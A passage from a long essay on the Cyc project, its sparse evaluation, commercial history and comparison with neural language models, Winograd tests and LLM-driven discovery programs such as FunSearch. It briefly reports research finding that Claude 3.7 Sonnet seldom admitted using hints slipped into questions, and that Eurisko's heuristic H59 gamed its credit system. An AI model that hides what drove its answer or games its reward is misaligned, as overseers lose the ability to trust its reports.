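Cyc did much better in a Pentagon test in July 1998. Hiltzik (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, reported that about a dozen teams each had to enter 300 pages of difficult material into their systems, which then had to answer complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored higher than all the others put together. Finney saw no conflict between this result and Pratt's visit. The Pentagon had supplied the relevant facts in advance, and Cyc was good at combining facts once its staff had entered them, whereas Pratt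 had asked about things nobody had thought to enter.

In 2010, Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran published a study of how easily an outsider could use ResearchCyc, the version of Cyc for researchers. They had earlier used it to improve web searches, so they were among its few experienced outside users. They found that it was hard to choose a microtheory and hard to follow the hierarchy. Every microtheory had a direct link to the one at the top, even if it also sat several levels below. The microtheory for clothing, for instance, belonged under the one for manufactured objects, but it also appeared directly under the top one. This would not necessarily stop Cyc from reasoning correctly, but a person looking for the right place to put a fact had thousands of apparent starting points.

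In notes written in 2016, Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, proposed how one might evaluate Cyc but did not test it. He expected nearly all of Cyc's assertions to be true, since people had written them. Measuring how much was missing would be harder, because nobody has a list of all common-sense knowledge to check against. Cyc was also difficult for newcomers to use, and it had no single task, such as translation, on which to score it.

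He therefore suggested taking a sample of everyday inferences and checking whether Cyc contains the knowledge each one needs. If it does, the next step is to see whether the inference engine reaches the answer, runs out of time or returns a wrong answer. If it doesn't, the next step is to find out how long it would take to add what is missing without spoiling other answers. He also wanted Cycorp to publish a good collection of examples with small variations, to show that Cyc could avoid applying the wrong rules. The few published examples mostly relied on simple classification and on limits to what can fill a role, such as the rule that only living things can eat.

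Davis estimated that an outside evaluation of Cyc would take four or five experts several months each, spread over a couple of years. Nobody appears to have done it. Davis and Marcus noted in 2015 that some organizations had evaluated Cyc privately, but the results were not made public. Liu found no scores for Cyc on public tests of language or reasoning, including the Winograd pronoun problems that Lenat recommended. Liu also wrote to Cycorp about benchmark results and got no answer.

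Davis thought that AI researchers, even those who worked on representing knowledge, regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". For facts about the world, they used Wikipedia or WordNet, a free dictionary database, and few tried Cyc. He compared this to mathematicians ignoring standard mathematical software and trying to extract the answers from Wikipedia. But he did not think it settled Cyc's value. Researchers might be neglecting something useful, and customers had kept paying for thirty years. The lack of evaluation is a reason to doubt Cycorp's claims, and equally a reason not to be sure that Cyc failed at everything.

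### Terrorists and heart valves

Cycorp listed many customers but described few of its projects in detail. The two best-documented projects each let people search a specialist collection of facts by asking questions in near-English.

The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. It had over 200,000 assertions about them, roughly 22 per entry. A typical assertion was that Lashkar-e-Taiba is an Islamist group founded in 1990.

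Users asked questions in four steps:

1. The user types a question in plain, fairly formal English.
2. Cyc finds pieces of CycL that might match parts of the question, and uses common sense to discard unlikely ones.
3. The user clicks on the right pieces, and Cyc combines them into a query, which the user can edit.
4. The inference engine looks for answers and gives its reasons for each.

One published question was which terrorists could learn to make which biological weapons. The answers included Masami Tsuchiya of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Cyc's wider knowledge plausibly helped here, because the answer depends on some general rule that connects training with ability, which a list of past attacks does not contain.

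Cyc also produced less sensible scenarios, including one in which al-Qaeda attacked the Hoover Dam, which is far inland, with a school of 1,000 dolphins it had trained to carry explosives. The journalist who reported this in 2003 also reported that, six months before someone mailed anthrax in 2001, Cyc had suggested that terrorists might do so. Without a count of all Cyc's suggestions, one can't tell whether this match was more than chance.

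The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, used a similar system from 2007 to help researchers find groups of heart patients. A researcher might enter "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve" and choose from the interpretations Cyc offered. Cyc then turned the request into database queries. A 2012 report describes Cyc as one component of a larger system, in which it used a standard query language to search a database of 120 million simple facts.

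Lenat said in a 2019 talk that the clinic's project had required 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of the knowledge base. Cyc already had 95 per cent of the assertions it used to answer the clinic's questions. If it used all the new ones, they made up the other 5 per cent, and it used about 2.4 million assertions in total, a tenth of the knowledge base.

This is the best evidence Cycorp has offered that general knowledge carries over from one job to another. But the 95 per cent that was already in Cyc could include more than common sense, such as its English dictionary and grammar, its treatment of dates and numbers, and whatever medicine earlier customers had paid for. Lenat's figure also does not show that Cyc needed all the knowledge it used, since a program may use a long chain of general rules to reach a result that a few lines of database code would give. Cycorp could have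 tested this by removing the everyday assertions and counting how many questions Cyc still answered, but it has published no such experiment.

Liu quotes anonymous former employees who suspected that ordinary database tools could have done much of the work. One thought experts had often ended up building a specialized solution inside Cyc "the hard way". These comments come from a web forum and may reflect personal grievances, but they fit the way Cycorp approached new customers. In 2016 Lucid, the company then selling Cyc, told MIT Technology Review that it interviewed experts and read a client's documents before adding the knowledge to Cyc. Builders of expert systems had worked in much the same way.

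A financial project shows more clearly what common sense could add. Lucid said that Cyc had found a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other, because an organizational chart showed they had sat next to each other years before. Any programmer could write that rule, but in an ordinary system somebody would first have to think of it. Cyc's advantage is that it may already contain the rule, along with many others that nobody expected to need.

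### OpenCyc and ResearchCyc

Lenat's plan to reach 100 million assertions depended on people downloading OpenCyc, a free version of part of Cyc, talking to it and correcting it. Hiltzik reported in June 2001 that the public would see Cyc that summer, but the following spring Stanford Magazine still described a planned release of 60,000 core assertions and 5,000 concepts. Lenat intended to make the rest public with a delay of 24 to 30 months.

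OpenCyc did appear and grew considerably. According to Davis, the last version, from June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and just over two million facts. But most of the facts placed things in categories, so users got a large classification with relatively few of the rules that were supposed to make Cyc different. ResearchCyc, which required a licence, had 500,000 concepts and five million facts.

Neither version attracted the crowd Lenat had forecast. In 2005 Cycorp tried an online game called FACTory, in which players marked statements as true, false or meaningless and scored points for agreeing with the majority. Lenat said some people played for 50 hours a month, but Liu could not find out how much knowledge Cyc gained from the game. In 2008 Cycorp opened OpenCyc to other programs over the web. Liu looked for applications that used the service and found none.

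Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in early 2017, explaining that the separate versions had diverged and that people were mistaking OpenCyc for Cyc itself. ResearchCyc closed in about 2019 without an announcement. Most of the public manuals and tutorials had disappeared between 2014 and 2016. Liu attributes this to the company's turn to commercial work. The timing makes that plausible, but Cycorp never confirmed it.

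The closures made Cyc even harder to judge. They also ended the experiment of letting outsiders teach it, which had always been too small to test Lenat's forecast that millions of volunteers would make Cyc learn faster.

### What its defenders see in it

Cyc's defenders seldom point to the number of people who used it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls it a "magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it. In *Doug Lenat 1950-2023*, Marcus, Lenat's last co-author, argues that machines still need a way to represent common sense and reason about it, though he does not expect Cyc to replace language models. He thinks young researchers should learn what Lenat attempted before they try something else.

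There is also evidence that Cyc influenced people who built other things. Guha, Cyc's technical director from 1990 to 1994, later helped create RDF and Schema.org, widely used standards for describing facts on the web. In *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)* (2023), Denny Vrandečić calls Lenat's work a beacon. Vrandečić founded Abstract Wikipedia, a project to write articles in a form that software can render in many languages. These projects share Cyc's aim of making knowledge usable by machines, but they use much simpler logic. If Cyc did influence them, its ideas spread further through languages simpler than CycL than through CycL itself.

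John Sowa (2026), one of the 1993 reviewers, wrote on a mailing list that he and Lenat had agreed on the fundamental issues. But since 2000 he and his colleague Arun Majumdar had been building systems that derived their knowledge from existing sources, with much less coding by hand. He accepted Lenat's view that machines need explicit knowledge, but not that people must type most of it in. The German journalist Lina Knees (2026) was more hopeful about hand-entered knowledge, describing the 25 million rules in *Linas Labor* as a labour of Sisyphus that could now help to make AI models more accurate.

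### Cycorp in business

Cycorp did better as a business than at forecasting. According to Whitten, Cyc's early sponsors included Apple, Kodak, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. After Cycorp became independent, about half its revenue came from government agencies. It covered its costs without borrowing, and its employees owned the stock. This freed Lenat from outside investors, but contracts diverted some of the work. In 2005 he said, "Maybe 50 percent of the funding we get pushes us forward" in the direction Cyc needed to go.

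This may explain part of the delay, since people building a customer's database tool were not teaching Cyc to read. It does not explain the missed forecasts for 1994, when the consortium was still paying for the project. Lenat had started Cyc to overcome the limits of expert systems, but his company outlived its rivals largely by selling such systems. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp described its business as "the last surviving large expert system company".

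Cycorp marketed Cyc as an alternative to machine learning. The company's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) argues that machine learning needs large amounts of data, finds correlations instead of causes and can't explain its results, whereas Cyc reasons from tens of millions of rules. Being able to give reasons is an advantage where someone has to check a decision, but it does not show that the decisions are better.

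Cycorp was still in business in 2026, nearly three years after Lenat's death. By late 2025 its website presented Cyc as "Machine Reasoning AI" for hospital operations, supply chains and company-wide stores of knowledge. According to a directory entry, *Cycorp Company*, hospitals across the United States license its ADVISOR products to guide decisions about patient care and operations in real time. A July listing by Parse (2026), a company that tracks how AI systems describe brands, mentions staffing, recording treatments for billing, and dealing with insurers that refuse to pay. These are sales descriptions, and Cycorp does not appear to have published a trial of the products. The tasks suit explicit rules because a hospital that disputes a bill has to say which rule applies.

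## How neural networks came to hold common knowledge, 1986–2026

In 1986, while Lenat's team was turning encyclopedia articles into frames, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on similar facts. The facts described two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same family tree. A typical fact was that Colin has an aunt called Jennifer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it then answered most or all of the other four correctly, depending on its random starting weights.

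Hinton's network had no entry for Colin's aunts. It had to represent each of the 24 people with just six numbers, so it could not treat them as unrelated names. After training, one of the six numbers separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Hinton had not supplied these categories, which someone would have had to enter by hand in Cyc.

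Four years later the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in thousands of short made-up sentences, with a vocabulary of 29 words. It could seldom predict the exact word, but it learned which kinds of word tend to follow, and it formed a small ontology from word order alone. Inside the network, nouns came to have patterns of numbers similar to one another, as did verbs. The nouns split further into living and non-living things, because different verbs go with each.

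### An upside-down cup

Language models do the same task with far more text. Take a fact from the slides of a talk by Lenat (2018), in *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer*, where one item of common sense is that an upside-down cup cannot hold hot coffee. Few people have ever written that down. But suppose the training text contains this sentence:

The cup was upside down when Ann poured the coffee, so at the end it was ___.

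The next word is probably "empty". If the cup had been the right way up, it would probably be "full". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and training measures the error from p, the probability it gave to the word that came next:

E = −log₂ p

An untrained model that treats 50,000 words as equally likely has an error of 15.6 on the word "empty". If training raises that word's probability to one half, the error falls to 1.

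The model can easily get some of that improvement by learning that an adjective is likely here, and that cups and coffee often occur near "full" and "empty". To prefer "empty", though, its weights must make "upside down" reverse the usual outcome of pouring. The training text may never repeat this sentence, but it will mention buckets, bowls and hats in the rain. The network has too few weights to store every sentence separately, but weights that work for containers in general lower the error on many sentences at once.

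Training reinforces anything that lowers the error, including shortcuts. If a crude association gives the right word 95 per cent of the time, little error remains to push the weights toward something better. Learning to predict words can therefore lead a network to store how cups work, but it does not guarantee that the network will apply that knowledge to an unusual cup.

The slides also contain nine sentences about people eating a pie: with ice cream, with rhubarb, with paper plates, with cold milk, with friends, with dinner, with enthusiasm, with spoons and with napkins. Lenat used them to show how much knowledge a reader needs to interpret "with". A model could acquire some of that knowledge from the text that follows such sentences, because a story may go on to mention washing the spoons but is unlikely to mention washing the friends or the enthusiasm.

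### An entry and a set of weights

Someone could type the fact about cups into Cyc in a few minutes. The table compares that entry with what a language model learns from text.

| | Assertion in Cyc | Regularity in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | A trained person, writing for the program | Many writers, usually writing for other people |
| Where it sits | In one entry, within a microtheory | Across many weights that also do other work |
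| How to correct it | Edit or delete the entry | Train further, or put the right information in the question |
| What it costs | About $7 on average | No separate price; one training run pays for everything |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Cyc cost roughly as much in total, but Cycorp paid people to write statements, while most of the cost of a large training run is computing.

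Facts are much easier to correct in Cyc than in a language model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located weights that helped a language model recall facts, and changed them so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to the tower from other places in Rome, so the edit affected more than one sentence. But in 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often failed to carry over to related facts. If someone edits the name of a person's mother, for example, the model may still give the old name when asked about the mother of that person's siblings. Cyc would apply its rules about families to the new entry.

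Language models can also fail to use a fact in reverse, whereas one entry in a knowledge base answers questions in both directions. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the mother only 33 per cent of the time. Text mentions Tom Cruise, for example, far more often than his mother, and mostly states their relationship in one order.

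### What Lenat had against networks

Lenat was once less hostile to the comparison. In their 1984 reply to AM's critics, he and Brown called the approach behind AM and Eurisko "the new generation of perceptrons". The perceptron was a simple neural network of the 1950s. They argued that both kinds of program get their performance from many small parts working together, and that both improve step by step. A perceptron adjusts the weights between its units, whereas Eurisko adjusted whole concepts and heuristics. Lenat and Brown thought this gave Eurisko the perceptron's source of power without many of its limits.

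Like neural-network training, Eurisko's credit system raised the worth of parts that had contributed to a success, and the heuristic H59 exploited this. But Eurisko could not calculate how changing each part would affect the result, as training does for each weight in a network. It had to try a change and wait to see whether it helped.

By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum saw such networks as a distraction. They attributed the enthusiasm for highly parallel machines to a taste for elegance. They also objected that a million people working on cancer would not find a cure in a fifth of a second, because each round of experiments depends on the last. But they allowed that their principles might not apply to seeing and moving, where neural networks later had some of their first large successes.

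Lenat kept up the criticism until his death. His "free lunch" objection was that a program that seems to learn from nothing is often using knowledge its builder has slipped in. He pointed to BACON, a late-1970s program that rediscovered laws of physics, including Kepler's laws of planetary motion, from tables of numbers. BACON took a few hours of computing, but its builder had given it only the relevant measurements, which Kepler had spent years identifying.

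This warning is fair for small demonstrations but harder to apply to a network trained on a large share of the web. Such a network still needs a great deal of input, but in text and computing instead of rules. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, or word pieces. By a common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Lenat had predicted that a program that started with almost no knowledge would learn slowly, and measured by the number of examples needed, he was right. But he underestimated how many examples would be available and how fast machines would process them.

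Lenat was also right that knowledge speeds up later learning. After training, GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Cyc was supposed to gain the same ability once people had entered enough assertions.

Another objection was that networks only match patterns. Lenat compared them with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. When a patient said that her dog's mother had died, ELIZA answered, "Tell me more about your mother," because it had matched the word "mother" and ignored the rest. Lenat called this a "veneer of intelligence" and thought people supplied the missing understanding themselves.

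Lenat wanted a program that would set out the arguments on both sides of a question instead of going by the most common pattern. His example was the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The Basque group ETA had carried out 75 per cent of the terrorist attacks in Spain over the previous thirty years, so past frequencies pointed to ETA. But ETA usually gave a warning before an attack likely to kill many civilians, and usually claimed responsibility afterwards. This time it had done neither and denied involvement, and the bombers turned out to be Islamists.

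A network can also go beyond the most common pattern by combining facts. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated an internal pattern for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This example links only two facts, and the researchers also found cases that were much harder to follow, but "pattern matching" describes it poorly if the phrase is meant to exclude combining facts.

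Lenat and Marcus had better evidence that the models of 2023 were brittle. ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. It gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether a skateboard would work as well with wheels that weren't round.

They also cited a study in which a model's answers about prime numbers changed sharply within a few months. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, noticed that every number in the test was prime. The model had gone from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime". Its early high score had never shown that it could test for primes, so the later drop was not evidence that it had lost that ability.

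Lenat also worried about cases with few examples. Suppose a pupil solving 11x − 34 = 10 has reached 11x = 44. If the pupil subtracts 11 instead of dividing by it, the answer is 33. A pupil who also borrows in every column gets 13 in the units and 2 in the tens, and writes 213. According to Lenat's slides, Cyc predicted this answer by combining the two mistakes, and some pupils do give it. A network that had not been trained on examples of both mistakes together might not predict it.

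The objection to neural networks that has lasted best is that nobody can inspect their reasoning as they can inspect Cyc's. Lenat and Marcus wanted a program to give its reasons for every answer, down to the source of each fact. Language models can now write out long chains of reasoning, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one. Cyc's justifications record the actual derivation, although they may include little about what happened inside a specialized module.

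Marvin Minsky thought both camps were wrong. In *Logical vs. Analogical* (1990), he wrote that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", and that purely logical systems could not represent the uncertain, approximate links people use to form new ideas. Later results count against his claim about networks. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs in ordinary language. The models learned to write such proofs by adjusting numbers, although one could argue that a model that writes its steps in words is no longer purely numerical.

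### The police and the demonstrators

Lenat and the builders of neural networks came to share one test. His 1995 sentences about police and demonstrators derive from a pair that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972. In one of Winograd's sentences, the city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated it.

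In 2011 Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed a test of machine intelligence made up of many such pairs, called the Winograd Schema Challenge. The pairs were supposed to be easy for people and impossible to solve by looking up which words usually go together. A competition in 2016 offered $25,000 for a score of 90 per cent, but the best program got 58 per cent.

Lenat considered this a test of real understanding. His 2018 slides still included the example of the police and the demonstrators, and in 2019 he suggested to Stephen Wolfram that Cyc and Wolfram's question-answering program might solve the challenge together. Cycorp has never published a score for Cyc.

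Language models solved it, using a method simple enough to fit in a few lines:

1. Replace "they" with "the councillors" and find the probability the model gives to the sentence.
2. Replace "they" with "the demonstrators" and do the same.
3. Choose the version with the higher probability.

Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google used this method in 2018 to answer 63.7 per cent of a set of 273 problems correctly, where guessing would get about half right. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7 per cent in 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 per cent with a model they had trained further on similar problems.

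Those problems came from WinoGrande, which Sakaguchi's team had built because they did not trust the old test. Some of the original schemas contain clues that may let a program answer by word association, as when one answer is a lion and the verb is "eat". The team paid online workers to write new problems, then automatically filtered out those that a program could solve from such clues, which left about 44,000. People got 94 per cent of the test questions right, and the best model of 2019 got 79.1 per cent. Lenat drew attention to this gap on Twitter in March 2020. Three years later OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4.

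Another weakness of the results is that the original schemas had been on the web for years, so models could have memorized the answers. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format. When it removed the suspect items from the test, GPT-3's score fell by only 2.6 percentage points, so memorization explains little of that result. Leaks are harder to rule out for later models, because companies disclose less about their data.

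In a 2025 study, Ine Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande questions, and every model they tested did significantly worse. They also searched training data for the original questions and found that memorization had made little difference. The models apparently depended on something about how the questions were phrased.

Several researchers who had promoted the challenge, including Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, wrote in 2022 that language models had defeated it, but that this did not show the models had common sense. That conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens Lenat's argument. He had claimed that statistics about text could not settle who feared violence. Models trained on text answer such questions correctly far more often than chance allows, even after allowing for leaked test questions and unintended clues. If they can do so without common sense, these questions are not the reliable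 test of it that he thought they were.

### Errors that remain

Critics have since moved to other questions. Marcus wrote in 2023 that language models give "an illusion of common sense", because rewording a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. He expected similar errors to turn up even if developers fixed one example.

A question that appeared in February 2026 asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The software company Opper put it to 53 models, and 42 said to walk, usually because the distance was so short. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five gave the right answer, to drive, every time. The models had information about car washes, but they followed the familiar advice about short journeys instead of using it. Training on prediction rewards this sort of shortcut, because walking is nearly always the right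 answer to a question like this. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, about 28 per cent also chose to walk.

The gap between models and people is narrowing on broader tests. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions about everyday objects, time and social situations. Its makers report that people without special knowledge average 83.7 per cent. The best model in late 2024 scored about 42 per cent, and a year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 per cent. Both models are now old, so their scores are better evidence of the trend than of current models' limits.

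Invented facts are a separate problem. Lenat and Marcus described a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of a claim and got a reference to an article that did not exist, with a real journal and the names of real authors. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI traced part of the trouble to scoring. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does better by guessing. On a set of obscure factual questions, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models:

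| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models gave nearly the same number of right answers, but the newer one made about a third as many errors, mostly because it was better at detecting when it did not have the answer. Cyc has less trouble with this, since it can search for an entry or an argument and report that it found none.

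### A knowledge base written by a machine

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, released in 2021, Peter West and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tested whether people who want common sense in explicit statements still have to write it themselves.

Researchers started from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday inferences written by online workers, such as "if someone starts running, they get in shape." They showed GPT-3 a few examples and had it produce millions more. They then asked people to judge 10,000 of the results, and trained a smaller network on those judgements to filter out bad inferences. Human reviewers compared samples from each collection.

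| Collection | Statements | Reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC, written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, strictly filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

GPT-3's unfiltered statements were less reliable than the people's, but the filtered collection was both larger and more accurate than theirs. A network about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, trained on the filtered statements, produced better inferences of this kind than GPT-3 itself.

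The comparison slightly favours the machine, because nobody had put the human statements through the same strict filter. Casual workers, not Cycorp's ontologists, wrote the statements in ATOMIC, which are short English phrases without quantifiers or microtheories and would take more work to turn into CycL. But the experiment reversed the order Lenat had expected, in which people would write the explicit knowledge first so that a machine could later learn from text. Here the machine learned from text first and then wrote the explicit knowledge, while people supplied examples and judgements.

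### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that the same pattern had recurred throughout seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use more computing overtakes the program. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing.

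Cyc fits the essay's description of built-in knowledge as well as almost any project, though the essay does not discuss it. Lenat had given a partial answer to the essay's argument in 1987, when he and Feigenbaum argued that faster machines cut the time for a search only by a constant factor. If computing gets a million times cheaper over forty years, the walker choosing among three streets at every corner can search blindly only about twelve corners farther. Lenat's arithmetic is correct, and Sutton's case would be weak if it rested on search alone.

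A program that learns from experience which options to ignore has fewer to consider at each step. Lenat had given that job to heuristics. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brad Allen described AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in these terms. Its networks learned from data and self-play the kind of knowledge that earlier programmers had put into chess programs by hand. Paul Harmon added that AlphaGo used moves that human players had considered and rejected, which no expert could have typed in.

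Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had also opposed Lenat, replied to Sutton within days. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the system. People had designed image networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and had collected and labelled the training photographs. He also objected to the growing cost in computing and energy. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered that learning wins where data are plentiful, but that a program needs some built-in model of the world for situations it has rarely met. Welling's point is close to Lenat's complaint about small amounts of data.

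Sutton disagreed with the many people who took language models as the best confirmation of his essay. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models use enormous computing power but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world against which to check whether an answer is right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and thought this might become another instance of the bitter lesson.

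Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has equipped them. He regarded training on text as a crude substitute for evolution that gives a network enough to begin learning from experience. Lenat and Feigenbaum had made the same point about newborns in 1987, but they concluded that the starting knowledge should be entered by hand.

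### Is training data another kind of data entry?

If Sutton is right that language models are full of human knowledge, a defender of Lenat could argue that the models confirm the data-entry thesis, because people still wrote the knowledge and only the way it gets into the machine has changed.

The argument works best for labelled examples. The Computer History Museum records that at the 2018 meeting Feigenbaum discussed a network that had learned to diagnose skin disease from photographs. When he built expert systems, he said, "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust." The gold bar was a doctor's whole judgement, written as rules. His team had built one such system for lung disease, with 400 rules and about 215 cases in which the doctor had explained the diagnosis. The skin program needed roughly 100,000 photographs, each labelled only with the name of a disease. In both cases, someone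 with medical training had entered what they knew for a machine to use.

Labels can even capture knowledge that experts can't put into rules. Denny Brown, another of the pioneers, gave the example of people who sort day-old chicks by sex. They can't explain how they do it, so they teach beginners by letting them guess and telling them whether they are right. A knowledge engineer would get very little from interviewing them, but a network could learn from their answers.

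Lenat claimed that somebody had to write knowledge for the machine, whereas people write ordinary text for each other. Feigenbaum said that computational linguists had failed to solve machine translation, and that programs succeeded once they had millions of sentences in two languages, including Canadian documents that the law requires in both French and English. The translators in Ottawa wrote those documents for Canadians. If their work counts as data entry, so does nearly everything anyone has written, and Lenat's thesis becomes only that machines learn from people.

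To turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors in the early 2020s. They wrote answers for part of a set of roughly 13,000 example requests, and ranked the model's answers to other requests. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The 13,000 examples were too few to contain what the model had learned from 300 billion tokens of text, and mainly taught it how to use that knowledge in an answer.

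Since then the work has grown into an industry that hires doctors, lawyers and programmers. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit them, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate it would spend the cost of Cyc, about $200 million, in four and a half months. Some of these experts write explicit criteria for judging answers. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. A criterion such as "advises the patient to seek emergency care" closely resembles a rule in an expert system, but the developers use it to grade the model's answer, not to derive it.

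Lenat was right that experts would continue to be paid to give machines their knowledge, and perhaps also about the scale of the work. Of the thesis's three claims, this best supports the claim that knowledge matters more than clever algorithms. A trained network would be useless if its weights were replaced with random ones, and better data often improves a model without any change of method. But the support is incomplete, because the knowledge in the text was available for decades before anyone had the algorithms and computers to absorb it.

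It does not support the claim that knowledge must be explicit, because written criteria and examples affect the model by changing its weights, and nobody can later find the physician's sentence in those weights and correct it.

The third claim was that people must write most of the knowledge before a machine can learn the rest. This holds only if "write" includes writing for other people. People mostly enter knowledge deliberately after the machine has learned from text, the reverse of Lenat's plan. The last stage may need less of this work than the payments to experts suggest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained further on problems whose answers a program could check, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But DeepSeek started with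 a model already trained on trillions of words, nearly all of them written by people.

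## Discovery programs that use language models, 2023–2026

Lenat came to think that AM and Eurisko stalled because they contained too little knowledge about the world. A language model contains a great deal of such knowledge, though unreliably, and can also write working code. Since 2023 researchers have used these models in searches much like Eurisko's, in which the model proposes changes to a program and a separate test determines which versions are kept.

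### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first well-known program of this kind. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. In two dimensions, the points form a three-by-three grid in which a line that leaves one edge comes back in at the opposite edge, and the largest cap set has four points. Each extra dimension triples the number of points in the grid, and the largest possible size of a cap set is unknown beyond six dimensions.

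The researchers wrote two pieces of code. One was an evaluator, which scored a finished set by its size. The other was the skeleton of a solution: start with an empty set, add the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line, and repeat. The skeleton left out only the function that gives each point its priority. FunSearch began with one that gave every point the same priority, and improved it like this:

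1. Pick two earlier versions of the function, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. Show them to a language model, the worse one first, and have it write the next version.
3. Run the result. Discard it if it takes too long, uses too much memory or produces an invalid set.
4. Otherwise, store it with its score and return to step 1.

After about a million attempts, FunSearch produced a function that built a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any mathematicians had found.

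A related search improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. If the bound is C, the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points or more when n is large. FunSearch raised C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, a small step given that the best upper bound is 2.756. Its answer was a program, so people could read it and see that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They then used this symmetry to build larger structures.

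### Eurisko's parts and their replacements

| Job | Eurisko | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Heuristics, which the program could also edit | A language model with fixed weights |
| Test the result | Simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes | An evaluator that takes up to 20 minutes |
| Choose what to work on | An agenda ranked by worth | Random choice, weighted towards high scores |
| Learn from success | Write new rules of thumb and reward their creators | Show good programs to the model in later rounds |

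Both programs depended on an exact test that took little computation, and their tests are much alike. Their proposals differ far more, because a random change to one of Eurisko's early heuristics usually broke the heuristic, whereas code edited by a language model usually runs.

However, FunSearch did not improve its own way of making changes, which was Eurisko's main aim. The same model wrote the first version and the millionth, so any blind spot in it lasted for the whole search. But FunSearch assigned no worth to rules, so none could gain it undeservedly, as H59 did in Eurisko.

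### AlphaEvolve and 67 problems

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in 2025. It follows the same loop but rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needs only thousands of samples from its language models, partly because those models are stronger and get more feedback.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They mostly had it write programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than programs that describe one. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the quality of the object it returns.

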